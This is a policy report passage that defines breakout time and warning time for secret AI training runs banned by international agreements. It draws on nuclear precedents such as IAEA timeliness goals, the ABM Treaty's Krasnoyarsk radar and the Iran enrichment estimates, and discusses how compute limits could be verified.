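# Breakout Time and Warning Time for Prohibited AI Training Runs

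## What breakout time and warning time measure

Breakout time is the time a party to an arms control agreement would need to get from a chosen first step to a forbidden capability if nobody interfered. Warning time is the part of that period that remains after the other parties find out. Both terms come from nuclear arms control. In agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), the forbidden capability is a model produced by a training run larger than the agreement allows. The two measures help to assess whether the other parties would discover cheating early enough to respond.

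### What a training run consumes

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Computers set the weights during a training run by repeatedly feeding data through the model, comparing its output with a target and adjusting the weights slightly. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that argues for halting frontier AI development.

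A training run consists of arithmetic, so its size is usually measured by the number of operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total for a run is called its training compute. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models of 2025. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or data centre. An agreement can set its limit in either unit.

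The operations run on specialised chips that differ in speed, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a data-centre processor from 2022) that would provide the same computing capacity. A chip that does the relevant arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data, and their relative speed depends on the number format used.

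An H100 running at about half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. A thousand, at the same speed per chip, would perform 10^24 in twelve days. Because more chips shorten a training run, every estimate of breakout time depends on how many chips the violator has.

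A large cluster of chips requires money, electricity and a building. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with a facility drawing about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. That power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. For much bigger sites, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months and the fastest completed buildout of a frontier facility at around four months.

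A run also needs engineers and researchers, who matter to an agreement partly as potential witnesses. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include interviews and whistleblower protection. A smaller facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

### Why proposed agreements limit training compute

Ideally an agreement would forbid dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can yet look inside a model and show another government what it can do. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques inadequate for letting outsiders verify the inner workings of frontier systems, and names computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead.

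The board's argument depends on chips being physical objects. Frontier training requires them, and the compute it uses has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easier to find than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Governments can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them. Production is also concentrated, and TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

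Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set a low limit, prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP. Algorithmic progress also reduces the training compute needed for a given capability over time. A limit that keeps a capability out of reach when the parties sign may not do so five years later, and the same number of hidden chips would then give a shorter breakout time. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore also restricts some research.

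Whether governments could verify such limits depends partly on how much they invest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that checking rules on AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years if states make serious efforts. One scheme it describes would need new verification hardware in the data centres and a separate, mutually verified facility for running confidential checks.

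As of late November 2026, no international agreement in force limits AI training runs, and neither do two recent understandings between the United States and China. In September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). Their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and the US Treasury Secretary said afterward that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

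### The terms on one timeline

Suppose a party to a future agreement begins a violation in month 0, say by moving chips into a secret building. The breakout time, B, is the time from that step to a usable capability if nobody interferes. The detection delay, D, is the time from the same step to a finding that the other party is willing to act on. The response time, L, is the time from that finding until some action takes effect.

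Let B be 10 months, D 6 months and L 2 months. The other party reaches its finding in month 6, and its response takes effect in month 8, two months before the violator would have had its model.

Warning time, B − D, is how long people planning a response have between the finding and the usable capability, which here is four months. The response window, B − L, is how long after the starting step detection can come and still be useful. Here it is eight months, and this is the figure that matters to whoever designs the monitoring. The response margin, B − D − L, is the time left over after both detection and response, and a negative margin means the warning came too late.

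Now give the violator twice as many chips and leave everything else alone.

| Quantity | Formula | Original case (months) | Twice the chips (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | B | 10 | 5 |
| Detection delay | D | 6 | 6 |
| Response time | L | 2 | 2 |
| Warning time | B − D | 4 | −1 |
| Response window | B − L | 8 | 3 |
| Response margin | B − D − L | 2 | −3 |

The model is ready in month 5, a month before anyone makes a finding and three months before the response takes effect, even though the monitoring is as good as it was. To recover the original two-month margin with the same response time, the other party would have to cut its detection delay from six months to one.

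This example makes two simplifications. First, it treats all ten months as computing time, so doubling the chips halves B. If two of those months go on preparation that extra chips cannot speed up, B falls to six months instead of five, and the margin is −2. Second, the table holds D fixed, although a bigger site may be easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above 10 megawatts and might fail below that. A violator that grows from 6,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents would cross that threshold, so the extra chips might shorten the detection delay as well as the breakout time, and which effect is larger depends on the case.

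Breakout time (B) and detection delay (D) must be counted from the same step, or the margin will be wrong even if the inputs are right. Suppose the violator in the first example moves its chips in month 0 and switches them on in month 3. An analyst who counts B from the move but D from the switching-on would get a D of three months and a margin of five, when the true margin is two.

The detection time D ends when a government reaches a conclusion it will act on, which may be months after the first suspicious sign. A satellite photograph in month 2 may lead to an argument about what the building is, then a request for access, then a refusal, and only in month 6 to such a conclusion. D is then six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a nuclear precedent for this separation. A 1989 US government assessment of verification for START, the strategic arms treaty then under negotiation,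 distinguished collecting information from evaluating the strategic significance of cheating and from having timely countermeasures. Collection and evaluation belong in D. Countermeasures belong in L, although preparing them in advance shortens L.

Gan studies a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Breakout time in this case is catch-up time, which is how long a secretly advancing rival needs to reach the level at which the leader has paused. In his model, the leader can restart while still ahead if detection delay plus response time is less than catch-up time, or if the pause was due to end before the rival catches up. The first condition is the same as a positive response margin, with catch-up time in place of B.

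D depends partly on chance. The same monitoring system might find one violation in its second month and miss another. Gan therefore uses a detection rate, m, which is the expected number of findings per month while a violation is under way. If that rate is constant, the average wait for the first finding is 1/m months, but some waits will be much longer. Even if the margin calculated from the average delay is positive, some warnings could therefore come too late.

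### Overt and covert breakout

A violator can use declared capacity, which is the chips it has reported and opened to checks, or hidden capacity, which is all its other chips. In an overt breakout, a government openly turns declared capacity to a forbidden use, perhaps after expelling the inspectors or announcing that it is leaving the agreement. In a covert breakout, it uses hidden capacity to build the forbidden capability while appearing to comply.

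The covert and overt routes need separate estimates, rather than an average, because almost every input differs. Suppose the violator in the first example has 5,000 hidden H100-equivalents, on which its run takes ten months, and 100,000 declared ones. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the declared chips would finish the same run in half a month. The violator does not hide this run, so detection is immediate. But with a response time of two months, the response margin is −1.5 months, compared with two months on the covert route, so the other party would be too late even if it began responding on the first day.

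The remedies differ too. When B is shorter than L, the response window is negative and no improvement in detection can help. The parties would have to shorten the response or reduce what a violator could do with its declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that tries to do both. Every chip sits in a monitored facility, the hardware stays off wherever monitoring cannot give assurance, and an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. They judge it technically sufficient but do not analyze questions of sovereignty. An overt breakout is largely a question of sovereignty, because a switch inside the violator's territory is of limited use to the other parties if the violator's soldiers are guarding it.

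Detection is the main difficulty in countering covert breakout, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more such buildings to search. Algorithmic progress lengthens the detection delay if it lets the violator use a smaller site, and shortens the breakout time if the violator keeps its existing site.

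Some cases fall between the two. A government might run a forbidden job on declared chips under a false description. The breakout time is then short, as it is for other uses of declared capacity, but detection is not immediate and depends on how well inspectors can check what the chips are doing. A government might also leave the agreement lawfully without enough chips for the run it wants, in which case B has to include construction time. Treaties often require notice of withdrawal, which gives the other parties some warning without any detection if the departing government waits for the notice period to end before it starts. A four-month notice period, about as long as the fastest frontier buildout so far, would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements compared in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

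Values for these cases are harder to find than definitions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open research questions how long an actor would need, from different starting points, to produce AI chips domestically, build a data centre or reach a particular level of model capability.

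## How nuclear arms control sets and uses lead times

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, are meant to detect that a state has removed material from a civilian site before the state makes it into a bomb. To plan inspections, the agency needs to know how much of each kind of material a bomb takes and how fast a state could turn it into bomb parts.

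### Quantities, conversion times and timeliness goals

A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of that isotope, which is about 0.7 percent in natural uranium, usually about 4 percent in power reactor fuel, and about 90 percent in weapons uranium. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched (HEU) and treats it as usable in a bomb without further enrichment.

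The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which nobody can rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn material in a given form into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimates assume that the state already has the conversion plants, has tried out the processes on dummy material, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. They exclude the time needed to transport the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

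The glossary's 2022 edition defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a bomb, so it is an allowance rather than the actual delay D. A timeliness goal is the target detection time for a class of material, and inspectors set their schedules by it. The physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) quotes the previous edition's goals in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The table lists them beside the 2022 quantities and conversion times.

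| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 in HEU | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
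| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Irradiated fuel gets a longer allowance because it is intensely radioactive and a state must chemically separate the plutonium from it, a step called reprocessing. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 still needs enrichment.

Suppose a state could convert a store of spent fuel into metal parts in three months, and inspectors check the fuel every three months. If the state removes some fuel the day after a visit, the inspectors discover the loss just as the last part is finished. The worst-case detection delay equals the interval between visits, so an interval as long as the conversion time can leave no warning time. If other governments need a month to respond, the interval can be at most two months. In this report's terms, the longest safe interval is the response window, B − L, with conversion time standing in for B. The IAEA's definition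 matches detection time to conversion time and makes no separate allowance for L.

These goals apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once. A state might instead remove small amounts over many months. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it when it closes a site's accounts, usually once a year. Standard agreements allow at most one routine inspection a year at small sites, which are those that hold no more than five "effective kilograms" of nuclear material and handle no more than that in a year. For plutonium, this limit equals five kilograms by weight, which is less than one significant quantity.

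### Why the goals are longer than the conversion times

For plutonium and HEU outside irradiated fuel, the one-month goal is longer than a prepared state would need to convert the material. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, compared the IAEA's conversion time of 7–10 days with the time taken to make parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He inferred from shipping and production records that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less. He therefore found the conversion time reasonable and the one-month goal "puzzling".

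Cochran's other objection would apply even if the goal were shorter. He argued that even a month gives too little time for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon, and that ten days would not be enough for IAEA staff to write a report, the agency's board to consider it and the UN Security Council to receive it. This objection concerns B itself, because when a state already has bomb-ready material, the response window may be negative however often inspectors visit. Cochran added that limited funds and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

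At large plants, measurement error adds a further difficulty. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, consider a reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Such fuel is about one percent plutonium, so a one percent error in measuring the plutonium is about 75 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error, or 246 kg of plutonium. That is more than 30 significant quantities, so even inspectors who visit on schedule every month may be unable to tell whether a bomb's worth is missing.

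Taking inventory more often would help, because less plutonium passes through between counts and the error is smaller. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories are impractical. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch smaller losses but cause more false alarms, and Kuperman and colleagues note that frequent false alarms have led operators to ignore or switch off detection systems.

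The IAEA has several reasons for its practice. An advisory group of outside experts proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis, as Cochran acknowledges. The conversion times are also for a state that has secretly finished all its other preparations, which few states will have done. The agency also aims partly to deter, and a state may hold back if it thinks early detection is likely, even if detection in time is not certain. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989), whose first author was an IAEA official, reported wide disagreement over how much timeliness safeguards needed. Many member states were then putting more weight on assurance that no diversion had occurred.

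Since the 1990s the agency has also looked at each state as a whole. Where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it may inspect some declared sites less intensively. The reasoning is that a state that diverted material would need a secret plant to process it, and inspectors with wider access would have a chance of finding that plant. Kuperman and colleagues reply that this approach requires high confidence that inspectors would find every secret plant, and that a state could send the material abroad for processing. Their reply seems right for separated plutonium, which needs little further work and only a small plant. Low-enriched uranium still needs months of work, which gives inspectors more time to find the plant.

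### Timely warning in US law and Nitze's criterion

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made lead time part of a legal test. Countries that buy American nuclear fuel generally need US consent to reprocess it. Under the act, officials must judge whether reprocessing would significantly increase the risk of proliferation, and must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion. To be timely, the warning has to come well before the country could turn the material into a nuclear explosive.

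The phrase "well in advance" makes this standard stricter than the IAEA's. A warning that arrived on the day the bomb parts were finished would meet a goal equal to the conversion time but fail the American test. Separated plutonium has difficulty passing that test because a prepared state could convert it in one to three weeks. A short conversion time does not decide the matter alone, however, because the act makes timely warning the foremost of several factors. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide who helped draft the act, held that the timely-warning test was a technical one. The Reagan administration also weighed a country's political record, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to reprocess for decades. On the administration's reading, trust in a government can make up for a short lead time, but this is of little use in an agreement between rivals.

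Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, gave the best-known general criterion for effective verification in 1988, when the Senate was considering the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He said verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. In this report's notation, such a violation must leave a positive response margin, B − D − L.

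Nitze's criterion does not cover violations too small to matter, and how small that is depends on what the parties already have. When both superpowers had thousands of warheads, neither would have gained much from a few extra missiles, so monitors could miss minor cheating and still meet the standard. A first nuclear weapon completely changes the position of a state that had none, which is why the IAEA's threshold is a single bomb's worth of nuclear material. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Small breaches can add up, and a series of them can show what a government intends.

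### The ABM Treaty's radars

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defence against each other's missiles. Such a defence needs interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads and large radars to track them. A country can build interceptors inside a factory and store them out of sight, but a large radar takes years to build in the open, where satellites can photograph it throughout.

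The treaty therefore restricted radars as well as interceptors. New radars for early warning of missile attack had to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding a defence of the interior. An agreed statement also generally banned other phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, if their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. A radar with an antenna of 100 square metres could emit up to 30 kilowatts on average. Radars for tracking objects in space or for verification were exempt from this limit.

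Suppose the radars take six years to build and the interceptors take two. A government that wants both ready at the same time starts the radars in year 0 and the interceptors in year 4, so the breakout time, B, is six years. Monitors who find the radars in year 2 have four years of warning. If they look only for interceptors, they have at most two years. Monitoring the slowest component gives the most warning, provided the component is also necessary and hard to hide.

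The treaty was tested in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from any border and facing across Soviet territory. The United States called it a violation. The treaty prohibited a radar in that position unless it was for an exempt use, such as tracking objects in space. The Soviet government said this was the radar's purpose, and photographs alone could not refute that explanation. The dispute lasted until 1989, when Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The long construction time had allowed six years of argument, and the radar had never operated.

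### The one-year estimate for Iran

The most widely quoted breakout estimate underlies the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. American officials said that Iran would have needed two to three months before the agreement to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that the new limits would keep that time at a year or more for a decade. Three limits accounted for most of the increase. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, down from some 19,000 installed, of which roughly half were running. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. It could keep only 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process), which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

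Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU). The time a task takes is the SWU it requires divided by the SWU the centrifuges supply each year. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that 5,000 SWU a year is enough to produce 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Iran's old centrifuges each supplied at most about one SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would supply at most about that much.

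The general formula is SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]. P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

| Starting material | Work needed (SWU) | Time on 5,060 centrifuges |
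|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,400 | 13 months |
| 203 kg at 3.67 percent, then natural uranium | 4,400 | 10–11 months |
| Unlimited stock at 3.67 percent | 1,500 | 3–4 months |
| Stock at 60 percent | 60 | 4–5 days |

(The calculation leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste from natural uranium, 0.7 percent in the waste from the 3.67 percent stock and 20 percent in the waste from the 60 percent stock. It also leaves out the time needed to rearrange the machines.)

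The second row approximates the agreement and gives a breakout time of a little under a year. The third shows why the stockpile limit mattered as much as the number of centrifuges. With the same machines and about 840 kg of 3.67 percent uranium, Iran would have needed less than four months. With 10,000 machines, close to the number it was running before the agreement, it would have needed less than two. The last row shows the effect of the enrichment limit. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

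The estimate covered the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb but not the time needed to make the weapon, so it understated how long Iran would need to produce a usable one. The IAEA's figure of one to three weeks for converting HEU compounds would apply only if Iran had finished everything else. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, as Castanet reported in *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, but intelligence agencies had to judge how much work remained.

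The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. A secret plant could make the real warning much shorter, and centrifuges are easy to hide. Miller's 5,000-SWU plant, with more modern machines, would draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres. Under the agreement, inspectors were to monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25, so that a secret plant would need a secret supply of both. If Iran refused access to a suspect site, the dispute procedure could take up to 24 days. This delay is part of D, but the one-year figure did not include it.

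The one-year breakout time was not permanent. President Obama said in 2015 that it could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the agreement, when Iran would be allowed more advanced centrifuges. It shrank much sooner, after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said Iran could produce one bomb's worth of fissile material in about 12 days.

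### What inspectors could account for after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA halted verification when the attacks started and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, according to a later agency report that Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). An agreement reached in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it void on 20 November.

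Inspectors visited undamaged sites that autumn, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, but they could not reach the bombed sites or verify the stockpile. The last figure for the stockpile was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said could be enough for as many as ten bombs, as Castanet reported. This is consistent with the table of significant quantities. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half times the significant quantity of 25 kg.

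Iran's enriched uranium remained unverified after a second war began in February 2026. In mid-2026 the IAEA described its access to the uranium as "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", in a report quoted by Financial Express in *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*. Its report of 13 November 2026 again listed the 440.9 kg as unverified, along with 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By then, seventeen months had passed without verification of material that the IAEA usually aims to verify within one month.

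The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started, as The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

No breakout estimate for Iran can now be based on verified inputs. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the other enrichment plants, and the number of working centrifuges is unknown. If Iran had access to the 60 percent uranium and just 200 old centrifuges at a hidden site, it could enrich one bomb's worth to 90 percent in under four months. If it had no working centrifuges, it would first have to build some, or try to make a weapon with 60 percent uranium. Analysts can estimate the time needed in each case but have little basis for judging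 which case is real.

The IAEA concluded that it could not confirm the absence of diversion, which is weaker than finding that diversion took place. Governments have to decide whether such a conclusion is enough to act on. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. A response can also damage monitoring. The bombing in June 2025 set back Iran's enrichment, but afterward the inspectors no longer knew where the uranium was.

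### From fissile material to chips

The arithmetic applies to AI training with few changes, with chips as the counterpart of centrifuges, not uranium. Training compute corresponds to separative work, and dividing the amount required by the rate of production gives the breakout time in both cases. A partly trained model corresponds to enriched uranium because it preserves the computation already done. A party that may lawfully train up to a limit can therefore start a violation from that point, much as Iran could have started from uranium enriched to 60 percent. The counterpart of a significant quantity is harder to define because it depends on which capability the parties fear.

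Hiding a large set of chips is harder than hiding centrifuges. The power used by Miller's bomb-a-year centrifuge plant would run fewer than 100 H100-equivalents, and a site with 10,000 needs over a hundred times as much. The ABM Treaty's approach should therefore work for large data centres, whose buildings and power supply take months or years to build. It works less well for a violator who can spread a run over many small sites or already has a suitable building.

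Accounting is weaker for chips, because a training run does not use them up. A state that makes a bomb from diverted plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory that an inspector can find by weighing carefully enough. After a forbidden training run, every declared chip is still in its rack. Inspectors can detect missing chips by counting, but to detect misuse they need evidence of what the chips computed between visits. Hidden chips can also be used for run after run until they fail or become obsolete, so an early gap in the accounts remains a problem for years.

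The amount needed for a violation also changes much faster for AI training than for nuclear weapons. Experts dispute the IAEA's significant quantities, and Cochran's organisation wanted those for plutonium and HEU cut to about an eighth, but physics limits how little material a bomb can use. No comparable limit is known for training compute. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a capability every year, a training run that would take 12 months on a hidden set of chips today would take three months on the same chips two years from now. Inspection intervals would have to shrink accordingly. By contrast, the IAEA still uses 8 kg for plutonium, decades after its advisers proposed numerical goals.

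The end point is more abrupt for AI training than for nuclear weapons because a trained model can be copied. A state with enough uranium for one bomb must repeat much of the work to make a second, so the other side may still be able to prevent an arsenal after failing to prevent the first weapon. A trained model's weights are a file, and even a trillion weights fit on a few storage drives, so the owner can have copies in several places within hours. Destroying or seizing chips after that would limit how many copies could run at once but would not remove the capability.

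## Choosing the start and end points for an AI training run

The one-year estimate for Iran had a clear starting point and a clear end point, when Iran would have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the same end point for nuclear breakout time. For AI, Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, until it succeeds. Outsiders can rarely know when a group started trying, and there is no agreed test for success. To estimate breakout time, an analyst has to replace both points with events that someone could date.

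### The steps of a prohibited project

A government that wanted to train a prohibited model in secret would roughly follow the steps in the table. The dates are for a hypothetical project with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and in practice some steps would overlap. The project's main training run uses 10^26 FLOP, which takes nearly four months at 10^15 operations per second per chip.

| Step | Starts in month | Months until first use | What other governments might observe |
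|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0 | 18 | Orders, budgets, scientists leaving their usual jobs |
| Chip diversion | 1 | 17 | Chips missing from a register, odd sales records |
| Site construction | 3 | 15 | Building work, cooling equipment |
| Power connection | 9 | 9 | New power lines, a large and steady load |
| Experiments | 10 | 8 | Little from outside; many short jobs if inspectors have access |
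| Main run | 12 | 6 | Continuous heat and power use, heavy traffic between chips |
| Post-training | 16 | 2 | Similar signs, possibly on fewer chips |
| Testing | 17 | 1 | Almost nothing from outside |
| Use | 18 | 0 | The system's effects |

Counting from the decision to start the project gives the longest lead time, but this is the least useful starting point because other governments may learn the date years later or never, so they cannot measure a detection delay from it. A human source might still expose the project this early. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, which would make it easier to notice when a group of them disappears from view.

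Chip diversion is the step most like what IAEA inspectors look for, and it is a good start point to use when deciding how often to count chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, parties would register the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A government that diverted chips could therefore wait up to 90 days before it had to explain the gap or lie about it.

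Chips that a government hid before signing never enter the register. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a partial solution from Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Inspectors would trace chips outside the giant data centres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Any chips they missed would already have been diverted when the agreement began, so the clock would have to start at a later step.

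*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on a breakout time that starts with construction. Its scenario is a country outside the agreement that has acquired the chips and is beginning to build. This starting point is sensible for a country building in the open, but it overstates the breakout time for a government that can move its chips into an existing factory.

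Once the site has power, the remaining time no longer depends on construction. In the example, that leaves nine months, half the total. Electricity records could reveal when the site got power, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw steady power.

Before a large run, engineers train many small models to choose the design, the data and the settings. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval under Scher and colleagues' draft, so a government could do some of this work lawfully before it decided to cheat, and those experiments would add nothing to its breakout time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a larger head start. Under Plan A, companies could keep inventing training methods but would have to publish them, and a consortium would decide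 which were too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once.

The main run is the natural starting point for declared chips, since they already have a building and power. Inspectors at a declared site could recognise training by the traffic between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much higher bandwidth than inference (running a finished model).

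Post-training is further training after the main run, such as training on worked examples or rewarding successful attempts at a task. It is the starting point for anyone who already has a suitable model, whether they trained, downloaded or stole it. Testing and use are too late to be starting points if the aim is prevention, because the weights already exist by then.

Moving the start point changes the breakout time but not the warning time, provided that the detection delay is measured from the same start. Suppose another government reaches its finding in month 7, during construction. Counted from the decision, the breakout time B is 18 months and the detection delay D is 7, which leaves 11 months of warning. Counted from the main run, B is 6 months and D is −5, because the finding came five months before that step, and the warning is again 11 months. Two analysts who agree on a project's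 timeline could therefore publish breakout times of 18 months and 6 months for it. Moving the end point, however, does change the warning time.

### What counts as having the capability

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification might cover claims such as how much compute was used in training, how a system performed on capability tests and what the system is used for. Any of these three measures could be used to define the end of a breakout.

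The earliest of these end points comes when a run crosses the agreement's FLOP limit. Analysts can calculate that date from the number and speed of the chips, and it matches the legal text. But the run may not have produced anything useful by then. On the example's 10,000 H100-equivalents, the main run passes 10^24 FLOP after about 28 hours and then continues for nearly four months. An estimate that stops at the limit makes the danger look months closer than it is. It can also miss the danger, because a run that stays just under the limit never reaches this end point, however capable the model is.

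A finished set of weights, which the example reaches in month 17, is the better end point for anyone planning to stop a project by force or by cutting its power, because the owner can then copy the file. But "finished" is imprecise, since developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, and a copy from month 15 might already do most of what its owner wanted. A completed run might also produce a disappointing model.

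Governments fear what a model can do, so a capability test result would be the most relevant end point. Plan A takes this approach. As Gan summarises it, the two countries pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts rather than at a number of FLOP. But capabilities are hard to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, and according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI capabilities have no equivalent. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities do not address unknown ways a system might fail. Outsiders cannot test a hidden model, so in a covert breakout they can only guess when the violator would be satisfied with it. They can try to test a declared model, but if it does not show the capability, they may only have failed to find the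 right way to prompt it.

Ending the count at the system's first use adds the time needed to connect the system to its task and to find enough chips to run it. This end point suits people worried about military or economic advantage, because a model provides neither until it is used. It is a poor choice for anyone worried about losing control of the system, because that could happen before then, during testing.

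A government worried mainly about being overtaken might count until the violator's lead is large enough to matter. In one of his cases, Gan assumes this takes 12 months of full-speed progress. Forethought argues that a secret project under Plan A could have superintelligence within a week if AI systems took over the research. These estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how fast software could improve, and there is little evidence yet to show which is right. A lead also depends on where each country started. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the same new model might give the United States a long lead but only allow China to catch up.

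### The limits in current proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits: the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025).

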